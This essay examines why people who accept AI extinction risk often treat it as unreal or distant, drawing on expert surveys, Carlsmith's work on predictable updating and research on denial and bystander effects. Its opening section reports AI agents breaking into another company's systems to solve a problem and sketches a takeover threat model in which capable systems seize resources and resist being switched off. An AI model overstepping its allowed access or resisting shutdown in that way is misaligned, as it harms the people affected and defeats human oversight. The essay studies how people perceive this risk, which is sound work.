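# Why people who accept AI existential risk often treat it as unreal or distant, and what this does to their policy judgements

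## What it means to accept a risk and still treat it as unreal

Many people who agree that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity still plan, vote and judge policy as if it could not happen soon. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make present AI systems possible, has described something like this in himself. He left Google in 2023 to warn that machines might surpass humans and take control. On 30 May 2023 he told the New Statesman that he did not believe his own warnings emotionally: "I just believe it intellectually." When the interviewer asked what stopped him from believing it, he said it was "too awful".

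Hinton was talking about existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Companies already give AI systems goals and increasingly let them act without supervision, and a system pursuing a goal may take steps that nobody intended. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. The fear is that later systems will outperform people at hacking, persuasion and designing viruses, and will run much of the economy by the time anyone wants to stop them. Control over money and machines helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to acquire it whatever its makers had asked for. Hinton expects that people will depend on such systems too heavily to switch them off. Yann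 LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, disagrees and called an AI takeover very improbable and rather easy to prevent.

### What experts estimate

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, so the available figures are opinions. The largest recent set comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024 it wrote to 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences the year before. It analysed 1,580 replies and published the results in September 2026. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 10%, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean was 18.3%. A year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI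 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The December 2024 answers still varied widely. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the commentator Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The 10% figure should be treated with caution. Only one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the group thinks its sample probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part in an earlier round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who already expect doom. A team at University College London asked different questions in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers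 and concluded, as Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that existential risk is not what concerns most of them. According to Portfolio, 3% named it as their main worry in answer to an open question. The two findings are compatible, because a researcher can give catastrophe a one in ten chance and still think first of disinformation when asked what worries her most.

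For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more sharply defined event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. In late spring 2026, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated how likely this was. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr reprinted in Greek, the median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. When the institute told both groups to assume rapid progress in AI, their estimates roughly doubled.

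Extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider extinction by 2100 more likely than this event. The institute's 5% therefore looks low beside AI Impacts' 10%. But AI Impacts set no date and counted a permanent loss of human control even if nobody died. It also asked different people, which may matter most. In an earlier exercise, the institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the "concerned" participants gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 20% chance, and the "skeptical" ones 0.12%.

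People who speak out in public tend to give higher numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC the same month that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gives about 50% without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gives 70% within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. These people chose to speak publicly, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes. But the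 phrase "accepts the risk" has to cover all of them, from about 10% to 70% and over different timeframes.

### Assent, credence and felt conviction

The loosest form of acceptance is assent, which means agreeing with a statement when asked, whatever one would bet or do. Most opinion polls on AI and extinction record assent. Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, which AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute try to elicit. Felt conviction is the sense that something is real and will happen. A person may have or lack it at almost any credence. A nervous flyer, for example, may feel that the plane will crash while believing that a crash is very unlikely.

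In 2023 Hinton gave existential risk from AI a high probability but had little felt sense that it was real. In the same New Statesman article David Barber, who directed University College London's Centre for Artificial Intelligence, said that he had heard the arguments about runaway machine intelligence but did not get "a visceral sense of them". He added that people do not give these systems the agency they would need to carry out such threats, so his lack of feeling was consistent with his opinion in a way that Hinton's was not. To judge whether someone's lack of feeling about the risk is odd, one therefore has to know how likely they think it is.

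### Late, unlikely, abstract

"Distant" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the event is far in the future. In 2015 Hinton thought that machines would not match the brain until at least 2070. When the New Statesman asked why that had not alarmed him, he answered that people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetime.

It can also mean that the event is unlikely, which people often confuse with its being far off. The institute's forecasts illustrate the difference. If the median expert's figures are spread evenly over the years, the implied risk stays between 0.06% and 0.09% a year through 2100. (The medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, so this may not be any single expert's view.) On those numbers, an AI catastrophe is improbable, but it is roughly as likely in a given year before 2050 as in a given year after.

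"Distant" can also mean abstract, as when someone knows the words "human extinction" but has no picture of what they describe. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked lay people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) reports that a large majority thought going from no catastrophe to 80% dead was worse than going from 80% to 100%. Significantly more people judged the second change worse when reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them. Schubert interprets this as people thinking by default of the immediate deaths. Someone can therefore accept that AI may cause extinction without having considered what extinction adds to mass death.

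An invented example shows how a person can have some of these without the others. Dorota is 45 and keeps the accounts of a shipping firm. In 2026 a pollster asks her whether AI could one day wipe out humanity, and she says yes. When her brother presses her for a number, she thinks about it and says 5% by 2060. She means both answers but feels little when she gives them. Her mortgage runs until 2049, and when she thinks of 2060 she thinks of being old.

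Then she reads a detailed account of how an AI system might design and release a virus, and she lies awake. The danger is now concrete to her and she feels it, but if her brother asked again, she would still say 5%. Within a month the dread wears off. Next, new results persuade her that the catastrophe, if it comes at all, will come by 2032. Her estimate is still 5%, but the average risk per year has risen from about 0.15% to nearly 0.9%, and she is as calm as she was at the start. Then engineers make a discovery that reassures her, and her estimate falls to 0.5%. If the pollster had called after each of these changes, Dorota would have said yes every time, because even at 0.5% she thinks the catastrophe could happen.

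### Construal level theory

Schubert wondered whether people think about the long-term future in a different frame of mind because it feels so remote. He was pointing to construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in full in 2010. They measure psychological distance from the self, here and now. An event can seem remote in time, place, likelihood or social relation (affecting strangers rather than oneself or one's family).

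Trope and Liberman's central claim is that people represent remote events abstractly and near events concretely. An abstract representation, or "high-level construal", keeps the gist of the event and its purpose, while a concrete one includes the setting, incidental details and how the event happens. Someone moving house next year might think of it as a fresh start, but the day before the move they might think about boxes, the van and a missing key. Trope and Liberman add that the reverse also holds, so thinking about something abstractly makes it seem further off. They also hold that the four kinds of distance affect one another. If something seems far away in time, people will also tend to find it less likely, even when they have learned nothing except the date.

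In this scheme, lateness and unlikelihood are kinds of distance, and abstractness is the way people think about distant things. The everyday word "distant" covers both, so it is easy to mistake a vague picture for a low probability. Abstract thinking draws attention to goals and values and away from practical obstacles, which for some choices can make a bold course look better, so the theory does not imply that people care less about whatever is remote. It does suggest that people represent extinction from AI as little more than a phrase, because it would be unprecedented and most people consider it both far off and improbable. They would picture the costs of preventing it more concretely, because those fall soon and on particular companies, jobs and products. Only experiments can settle whether judgements about AI follow this pattern.

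### The claim and its rival explanations

The suspicion that people who accept the risk do not take it seriously combines two claims. The first is that these people reason as if the danger were remote. The second is that, as a result, drastic measures look more extreme to them than their own beliefs warrant. A drastic measure here is a policy that imposes large, immediate costs or restrictions, such as a halt to the training of the most advanced AI systems or an enforced treaty. The first claim could be true and the second false. Someone may well think of extinction only as a phrase and still be right to oppose a halt because she expects it to fail.

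AI Impacts' figures show how hard it is to tell from people's stated credences whether they treat a risk as unreal. Portfolio reports that 51% of the researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts also asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and only 34% chose a slower one, the same share as chose a faster one. If similar people answered both questions, at least a sixth of them saw at least a 10% chance of disaster but did not prefer a slower pace. That looks like a belief–action gap, the difference between what a stated credence seems to call for and what the person does or supports. Fear of handing the lead to a rival cannot explain it, since the question was about the global pace. But some of these researchers may expect large benefits from speed, or may think the dangerous period begins after those five years,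 in which case their two answers do not conflict.

There are three main explanations of the gap. The first is that people believe in the risk without feeling it, as Hinton said of himself and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued, so the belief does little to motivate them. The second is that social pressure and self-interest keep people who understand the danger from speaking or acting on it. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, applied the first explanation to OpenAI and the second to Anthropic. He wrote that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized" the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well but could not get out of the race. The third is that the gap is reasonable, because the estimates are shaky, one person can do little, and the proposed remedies might not work.

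## The view that people believe the risk but do not feel it

When someone first mentioned the danger from AI to Joe Carlsmith, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments, found them strong enough to take seriously and went to work on the subject, but the danger still did not feel real to him. Late one night at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he asked a man in the kitchen how to picture an AI killing everyone, and the man said "whirling knives". Nuclear war made Carlsmith think of charred cities and a pandemic of body bags, but AI made him think of nanobots, which he was not good at imagining.

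Carlsmith gives this account in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He uses "head" for the opinion he would state and "gut" for the conviction he feels. Many people he met in the field had the same split between the two. He thought they simply went on expecting normal life, and were not shielding themselves from a painful thought, which was Hinton's explanation of his own case.

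Carlsmith thinks that the feeling of unreality affects people's estimates of the risk as well as their motivation to act on it. In his view, people consult their feelings when they estimate the probability, so they give too low a probability to a danger that feels unreal.

Carlsmith's main comparison comes from Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, who wrote, "Abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world." She argues that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it had not happened yet. Carlsmith adds the example of young men who set off to war dreaming of glory. Some of them would have said beforehand, if asked, that the trenches would be unpleasant and that they would probably see friends die, but they were still shocked when this happened.

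Grace chose a catastrophe that did happen. In the 1930s many people in Britain also feared that bombers would drop poison gas on their cities, which never happened. So the vagueness of a danger is not evidence for or against it.

Carlsmith used to treat his own calm about AI risk as evidence, thinking that if he did not feel the risk, perhaps he should be more sceptical of it. He still says that anyone who professes a belief without feeling it or acting on it should stop and wonder. But he gave his calm less weight after noticing that his gut feelings could fail to reflect what he already believed. A friend once remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and he agreed. Months later, researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the picture, he felt more inclined to believe that he was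 living in a simulation himself. Yet he would have been very confident beforehand that somebody would soon do such an experiment, so the news should hardly have changed his view.

### What distance does to an estimate

Carlsmith's worked example concerns a future AI model, which he calls GPT-6 and which was years from release when he wrote. Suppose a woman gives an 80% chance that this model will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. If it is, she puts the chance of doom (his short word for an existential catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals) at 50%. If it is not, she puts it at 10%. Her overall credence is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

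0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Now suppose that the model seems far away when she answers. She can say the words "scary smart", but they do not frighten her, so she puts doom at only 20% in that case:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%

Her arithmetic is correct. But when she meets such a model she will be frightened and say 50%, so its distance now is making her understate the risk by more than half. Carlsmith thinks that many people do not split the question this way, and instead check how alarmed they feel, notice little alarm, and say something like 10%.

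These estimates would let someone take money from her. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in the event of doom, and that it really could pay. At 20%, the ticket is worth $20 to her, so she agrees today to sell it for $30 if the model turns out scary smart. When the model does, her credence jumps to 50%, and she has to sell for $30 a ticket she now values at $50.

Carlsmith stops there, but a buyer who foresaw the jump could make her loss certain. He offers her the ticket back for $50, which she now considers fair, and this leaves her $20 down. In case the model disappoints and the sale never happens, he also makes a side bet with her at her own odds. He pays her $4 if the model is scary smart, and she pays him $16 if it is not, so she ends up $16 poorer either way. All the money changes hands when the model appears, so collecting it does not depend on surviving a catastrophe.

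The bet shows that her 20% today is inconsistent with her 50% later, but it doesn't show which is wrong, because her later fear might be the mistake.

### How far a credence may rise

Carlsmith shows that a consistent person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. There is a 99% chance that her credence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the expected change is zero. Similarly, the woman who says 42% has an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%. Consistency requires only that the average of her possible later credences equal her present one, since otherwise she could move towards that average now.

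This limits the chance she can give to becoming much more worried. Let *p* be her credence today and *q* the chance that it will one day reach *x* times *p*. Her credence cannot fall below zero in the other cases, so the average of her later credences is at least *q* × *xp*. That average must equal *p*, so *q* is at most 1/*x*. She should never give more than a 50% chance to her credence doubling, or a 10% chance to its rising tenfold.

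The rule is hardest to satisfy for people whose credence is very low. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of doom at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He has since called even that too generous, and he doubts that such estimates make sense. Anyone who holds that number must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. Suppose someone else puts doom below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument. If she sees a 10% chance of such a paper, and would go above 1% on reading it, her credence should already be above one in a thousand. The rule applies equally to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must see less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

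A single doubling is weak evidence of inconsistency, since the rule allows it up to half the time. The recent doubling of the median in AI Impacts' survey would not show that the researchers were inconsistent, even if the same people had answered both times. Three doublings in a row would be stronger evidence, because a consistent person should have given them a chance of at most one in eight.

Some people can expect to grow more worried about something they rightly think improbable. Carlsmith credits Grace with the example of a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell her so. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks powerful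 AI is probable and doom unlikely may be in the same position, expecting her worry to rise as the technology arrives and fall once it proves safe. But the missing sign raises the passenger's estimate by only two points, so it could not explain a sudden jump to 50% at the one-mile mark.

Carlsmith found an error of this kind in his own work. His 2021 report put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%. It also gave a 65% chance that AI systems advanced and independent enough to pose the danger would exist by then. If almost all of the danger comes from such systems, the two figures imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, once they exist. He would then be 92% sure that things would turn out well, even while facing machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion. When he imagined being in that situation, he expected to be far more afraid than that. He soon more than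 doubled his 5% estimate. Keeping the 65% and raising the 8% to just over 15% would be enough to do this. He allows that he may have received new evidence, but thinks it at least as likely that he had been wrong.

He also warns against taking the rule too literally. Someone asked how likely it is that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. The rule implies that she should have been almost certain never to make such a jump, but her judgement is still reasonable. People do not have a full set of expectations about their own future opinions. Grace suggested to him that people can also hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, which would explain why his own worry rises and falls from day to day. If so, he may be calm on some days only because he is not thinking of some of the reasons for worry.

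### Why the feeling might lag behind

Carlsmith's evidence is mostly about himself, but psychologists have studied the same split in other people, with less frightening risks. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge a risk and react to it emotionally at the same time, and that when the two diverge, they often act on the emotion. The judgement depends on how likely and how bad the outcome is, while the emotion depends more on how vividly people picture it and how soon it will come.

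In some experiments, researchers told volunteers that a countdown might end in a painful electric shock, and measured their heart rate and sweating. People reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the stated probability of a shock made no difference unless it was zero. Monat told people that the shock would come after one, three or twelve minutes, and the longer the wait, the less anxious they were.

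In another study, Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a loss of $20. The answer rose from $1 when the chance of the loss was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For a brief, painful shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. This suggests that feeling the danger from AI might not make people respond to it in proportion. A person who comes to feel it may feel much the same at 1% as at 50%, and go from doing too little to doing too much.

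An experiment on patients with damage to the front of the brain comes closest to showing belief without feeling. Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues had them draw cards from four decks, two of which paid well but occasionally brought ruinous losses. The patients understood the game and wanted to win. Healthy players began to sweat before they drew from a dangerous deck, but the patients did not, and they kept going back to those decks until many went "bankrupt". Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the injuries may have impaired something else as well, and that the patients would have beaten the healthy players if the risky decks had been better on average. So a lack of fear leads to bad choices only where fear would have been a good guide.

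People are slow to buy flood insurance even when the government pays much of the premium, but they are much more likely to buy it if they have been through a flood or know someone who has. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that this held even among people who considered a flood equally likely. Something other than how likely they thought a flood was must have influenced them, and it may well have been how real a flood seemed. Nobody has experienced human extinction or knows anyone who has, so nobody can come to feel that risk in the same way.

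Evolution may add to the problem, since people fear a caged spider they know to be harmless but feel little about cars and cigarettes. Loewenstein and colleagues suggested that precautions against global warming might require more public fear than the subject arouses. The campaign group PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, takes the same view of AI risk. Its article *The difficult psychology of existential risk* points out that a superintelligent machine has none of the features people instinctively fear, such as height or sharp teeth. People may accept that humanity could end, the group writes, "but they will not feel it". PauseAI offers this to explain why its warnings get so little response, but has no data of its own to show that the explanation is right.

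### Whether to trust the fear that comes later

If fear grows as an event approaches, the frightened woman in Carlsmith's example may be the one who is mistaken. Ned Welch, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, offered students $1 to tell a joke in front of their class a week later. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, he let them all change their minds. Six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 volunteered. In a second study, he showed some students a frightening film clip before they first decided, and only 6% of them agreed, compared with 33% of the others. This suggests that fear also caused the six to back out in the first study. The groups were small, but those six probably learned nothing new about joke-telling during the week.

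Carlsmith accepts the objection for some cases. A person with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she should not raise her estimate now for that reason. About AI, though, he generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He also thinks that understanding a word like "superintelligence" takes more than agreeing with a sentence that uses it, just as a soldier understands what a casualty is better than a journalist who has the accurate count. By the same principle, if his later self looks at a powerful AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should be less afraid today.

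The shock experiments suggest a distinction between fear caused by nearness and fear caused by evidence. The volunteers grew more afraid as the shock drew nearer, although its probability had not changed. Someone who meets a powerful AI model will also be nearer to the danger, but she will see what the model can do and whether it deceives people. Today's estimate of the risk should already allow for any such evidence she can foresee, but not for fear that comes from nearness alone. Carlsmith calls the choice between the earlier and the later view a judgement call, and his argument is only as strong as a person's ability to tell the two kinds of fear apart.

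### Learning from uneventful days

People may give a danger less weight when they learn about it from their own experience, whether or not they feel it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices for small sums of money. In one, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Half of the students read these odds. The other half learned what the options did by pressing two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked before choosing one for real.

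Of those who read the odds, 64% took the small certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. The students who pressed the buttons typically tried each one only about seven times, so 12 of the 25 saw the large loss less often than its true frequency, or not at all. All 12 chose the gamble, as did six of the 13 who saw the loss at least as often as expected. Recent results also predicted the students' choices better than earlier ones, and a rare event is seldom among the most recent results.

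Researchers then disagreed about whether the effect was psychological or just a result of small samples. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that the students had weighed what they saw sensibly but had seen too little. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the effect goes beyond sampling error. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig later pooled the research in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* and described the difference between reading and experiencing as systematic.

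The dispute hardly matters for extinction, because nobody's sample will ever contain one. It is less clear which of Hertwig's two groups people resemble when they think about AI. Most people learn of the danger by reading or hearing about it, like the students who read the odds and gave the rare loss too much weight. But after reading an estimate of the risk, they go through thousands of days on which nothing terrible happens, and they can change their minds. In later experiments, people were told the odds and also saw the results over repeated rounds. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20, they tended at first to take the certain loss, but came to prefer the gamble within five rounds of seeing the results. If this carries over to AI, a warning should have most effect just after people hear it.

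### Numbers too large to feel

The size of the catastrophe may also weaken people's emotional response to it. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (2007) argues that people need to feel something about a number before it means anything to them, and that mass death produces too little feeling. Slovic mainly wanted to explain why governments and publics have ignored genocide, but he also cites the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi on nuclear war. Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead because he could not multiply one man's suffering by that number.

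The experimental evidence for this idea is weaker than its fame suggests. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people saw more benefit in saving a fixed number of lives when fewer people were at risk. For instance, they preferred saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiments, and FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry on the 1997 paper, classes the overall result as mixed. Three attempts to reproduce the first study failed and showed the opposite effect.

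Even if the original result held up, it would not apply well to extinction. If people care about the share of those at risk whom they can save, preventing extinction should impress them greatly, since it saves everyone. Schubert found that most people think the first 80% of deaths are worse than the last 20%. This fits better with numbing that grows with the death toll, though he explained it differently.

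Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the view that AI could kill everyone, drew on similar research in a 2008 chapter on how biases distort judgements of global risks. He cited a survey in which people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He added that people also seem to put extinction in a "separate magisterium", where someone who would never hurt a child remarks that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He based this on conversations and offered no experiment to support it.

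Yudkowsky also drew on research about floods. Dams and levees stop small floods, so people feel safe and build on the plain, and a flood that overtops the levee then does more damage. He concluded that people treat the worst thing they remember as the worst thing that can happen. But his chapter ends by warning those who enjoy finding biases in their opponents to deal with the facts first, because a psychological explanation for someone's calm does not show that there is anything to fear.

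### Near and far thinking

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gives a different reason why beliefs about the distant future may have little effect on what people do. On his blog in the late 2000s, he recast construal level theory as a contrast between "near" thinking, which focuses on practical obstacles, and "far" thinking, which focuses on goals and values.

Hanson added a social explanation. People need to make decisions that work and to make a good impression, and he suggested that they do the first mainly in near mode and the second mainly in far mode, where they can express admirable views without having to act on them. If he is right, someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity is partly showing that she is thoughtful, so it would be unsurprising if she left her pension plans unchanged. His explanation is a conjecture based on construal level theory,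 and the experiments behind that theory did not test it.

Distance can also mislead people who are worried about AI. Hanson, who doubts the usual arguments for AI doom, has pointed out that distance makes people too confident in simple theories because they do not see the complicating details. Worried people may therefore be accepting a simple story about how AI takes over, just as calm people may be neglecting a danger because it is far off.

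### Imagining it, and what that costs

*Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a post on the blog The Violet Hour, accepts Carlsmith's description of the split but not his diagnosis. It argues that the mistake is more a failure of imagination than an error about probability. People agree with an argument, it says, without working out what would happen in the real world if it were true. The post therefore offers a story in which firms hand more and more decisions to AI systems that are each slightly off target, until people no longer control the economy.

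A story of this kind is useful for checking whether the steps of an argument can fit together, but it also makes the outcome seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a 1982 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave a higher figure, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. So a person who imagines an AI takeover to correct a credence that is too low may end up with one that is too high.

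Coming to feel the risk may also harm a person. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a reply to Carlsmith by a student named Nathan, whose feelings caught up with his beliefs about AI at about the same time as he grasped that he would one day die. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, put off exams and found it harder to judge which causes mattered most. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thought his views had improved somewhat, but he did not think this was worth the harm. He had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time, and he warns that his case may not be typical. Carlsmith replied that how to form accurate beliefs and how to live with them are separate questions, and both need attention.

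Fear can also fail to produce the intended action. Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer that varied in how frightening they were. Loewenstein and colleagues report that the most frightening film did the most to reduce smoking, but also made people less willing to have a chest X-ray, which might have shown that they were ill.

Nathan's case also raises doubt about how much a lack of feeling explains inaction. He wrote that he had always been very good at acting on beliefs he held only intellectually, so he had little to gain from feeling them. Carlsmith, too, made AI risk his work while it still seemed unreal to him, and Hinton left Google over a danger he said he did not feel. These are unusual people, and most others may well need to be frightened before they act. But if some people can act without feeling the risk, the lack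 of feeling cannot be the whole reason others do so little.

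## The view that social pressure and interest keep the risk from being acted on

Someone who would act on a danger if she were alone may do nothing when her colleagues look calm, nobody at work welcomes the subject, or her salary depends on the technology that worries her. If this is why people who accept the risk from AI do so little about it, frightening them individually will not help much, since many of them are already frightened.

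### Three kinds of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen grew up in apartheid South Africa and came to wonder why others with the same upbringing seemed not to see its injustice. He met a similar puzzle in Israel, where he began studying the interrogation of Palestinian detainees with the human rights group B'Tselem in 1990. Their report on violent and illegal methods got wide press coverage. Some people replied that what it described had not happened, some that it was not torture, and some that it was justified. Liberals were uneasy, but Cohen saw no outrage, and the silence soon returned. This went against human rights workers' usual belief that people would react if they knew.

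Cohen (2001), in *States of Denial*, distinguishes three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people reject the fact. In interpretive denial, they admit that something happened but call it something milder, such as "moderate physical pressure". In implicatory denial, they accept both the fact and its usual name, but not what it implies for their own conduct. Cohen's example is a passenger who sees a mugging on the underground and tells himself someone else will deal with it.

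With AI, literal denial would mean insisting, whatever the evidence, that no machine could threaten humanity. If an AI system broke into another company's systems and a manager called it a testing mishap, the manager might be in interpretive denial. But people who accept the risk can only be in implicatory denial, like a researcher who gives extinction a one in ten chance and goes back to making an AI system more capable.

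The term does not always imply blame. Cohen says that such excuses "may be perfectly justified", since it might be stupid to tackle a mugger. He is harder on people who know what should be done, have the means to do it and would face no risk in doing it. Few people who worry about AI fit that description, though the heads of AI companies come closer than most.

### A warm winter in Norway

The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent a year studying implicatory denial in a Norwegian mountain town she calls Bygdaby. That winter the lake did not freeze, the ski area used artificial snow for the first time, and the town lost tourist income. Newspapers linked the weather to global warming. Yet residents did not write to the editor, press politicians or cut down on fossil fuels, according to a summary of Norgaard's book in *Living in denial*.

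The residents of Bygdaby avoided thinking about the climate because it made them feel bad, not because they were indifferent. One resident, quoted by Norgaard in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, found it depressing to think about melting ice and floods. Norgaard's *People want to protect themselves a little bit* (2006) describes fear, helplessness and guilt, and a threat to people's sense of who they were. Their reaction is close to that of Hinton, who remarked that the danger from AI was "too awful" to believe, and unlike that of Carlsmith, to whom the danger did not feel real.

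They also helped one another avoid it. *Kari Norgaard on denial* describes shared norms about what to notice, which feelings to show and what to talk about. According to a review by the Society of Environmental Journalists, people kept a stoical face, recycled, turned to their shopping and bills, or said that Americans were worse.

Norway was a good place to study this, because its people had seen little of the organised misinformation about climate change that circulated in the United States. But Norgaard observed and interviewed people in only one town. Without a second town where people talked freely to compare it with, she could not show that the silence caused the inaction. Both may have come from a sensible belief that a town of 14,000 people could not do much about the climate.

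### Smoke in the waiting room

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment that tested more directly whether company stops people from acting. Students filled in questionnaires while smoke came into the room through a vent, and some stayed until they were coughing. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three real subjects sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

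Being in a group of three discouraged reporting more than the drop from 75% to 38% suggests. If each student had kept a lone student's 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of the three would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). So most of these groups probably contained someone who would have reported it if alone. The 38% is a rough figure, however, because there were only eight groups, five of which did nothing.

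Yudkowsky's post *Bystander Apathy* gives the two usual explanations. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person hopes somebody else will take the trouble and the risk. The other is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is unsure what the smoke means and looks at the others while trying to appear calm, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. The term also covers any case in which most people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not.

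Darley and Latané found diffusion of responsibility even when people could not see how others were reacting. Their subjects heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

Researchers have measured pluralistic ignorance in opinion on climate policy. Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half*, asked Americans whether they supported major climate policies such as a carbon tax, and what share of Americans they thought did. Between 66% and 80% supported the policies, but the average guess was between 37% and 43%. Many supporters therefore thought they were in the minority. This may well discourage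 people from speaking up, though the survey did not measure its effect on behaviour.

Other people do not always have this effect. Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. The students had more reason to check each other's reactions, because smoke from a vent might be steam, while a street fight is easy to recognise. The danger from AI is closer to the smoke, because even specialists disagree about what they are seeing.

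### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) He argues that a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave, because nobody will look foolish by walking out. People assume that the alarm tells them there is a fire, but in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*, Yudkowsky says he cannot remember an alarm that turned out to be a real fire, and that smoke under a door is better evidence.

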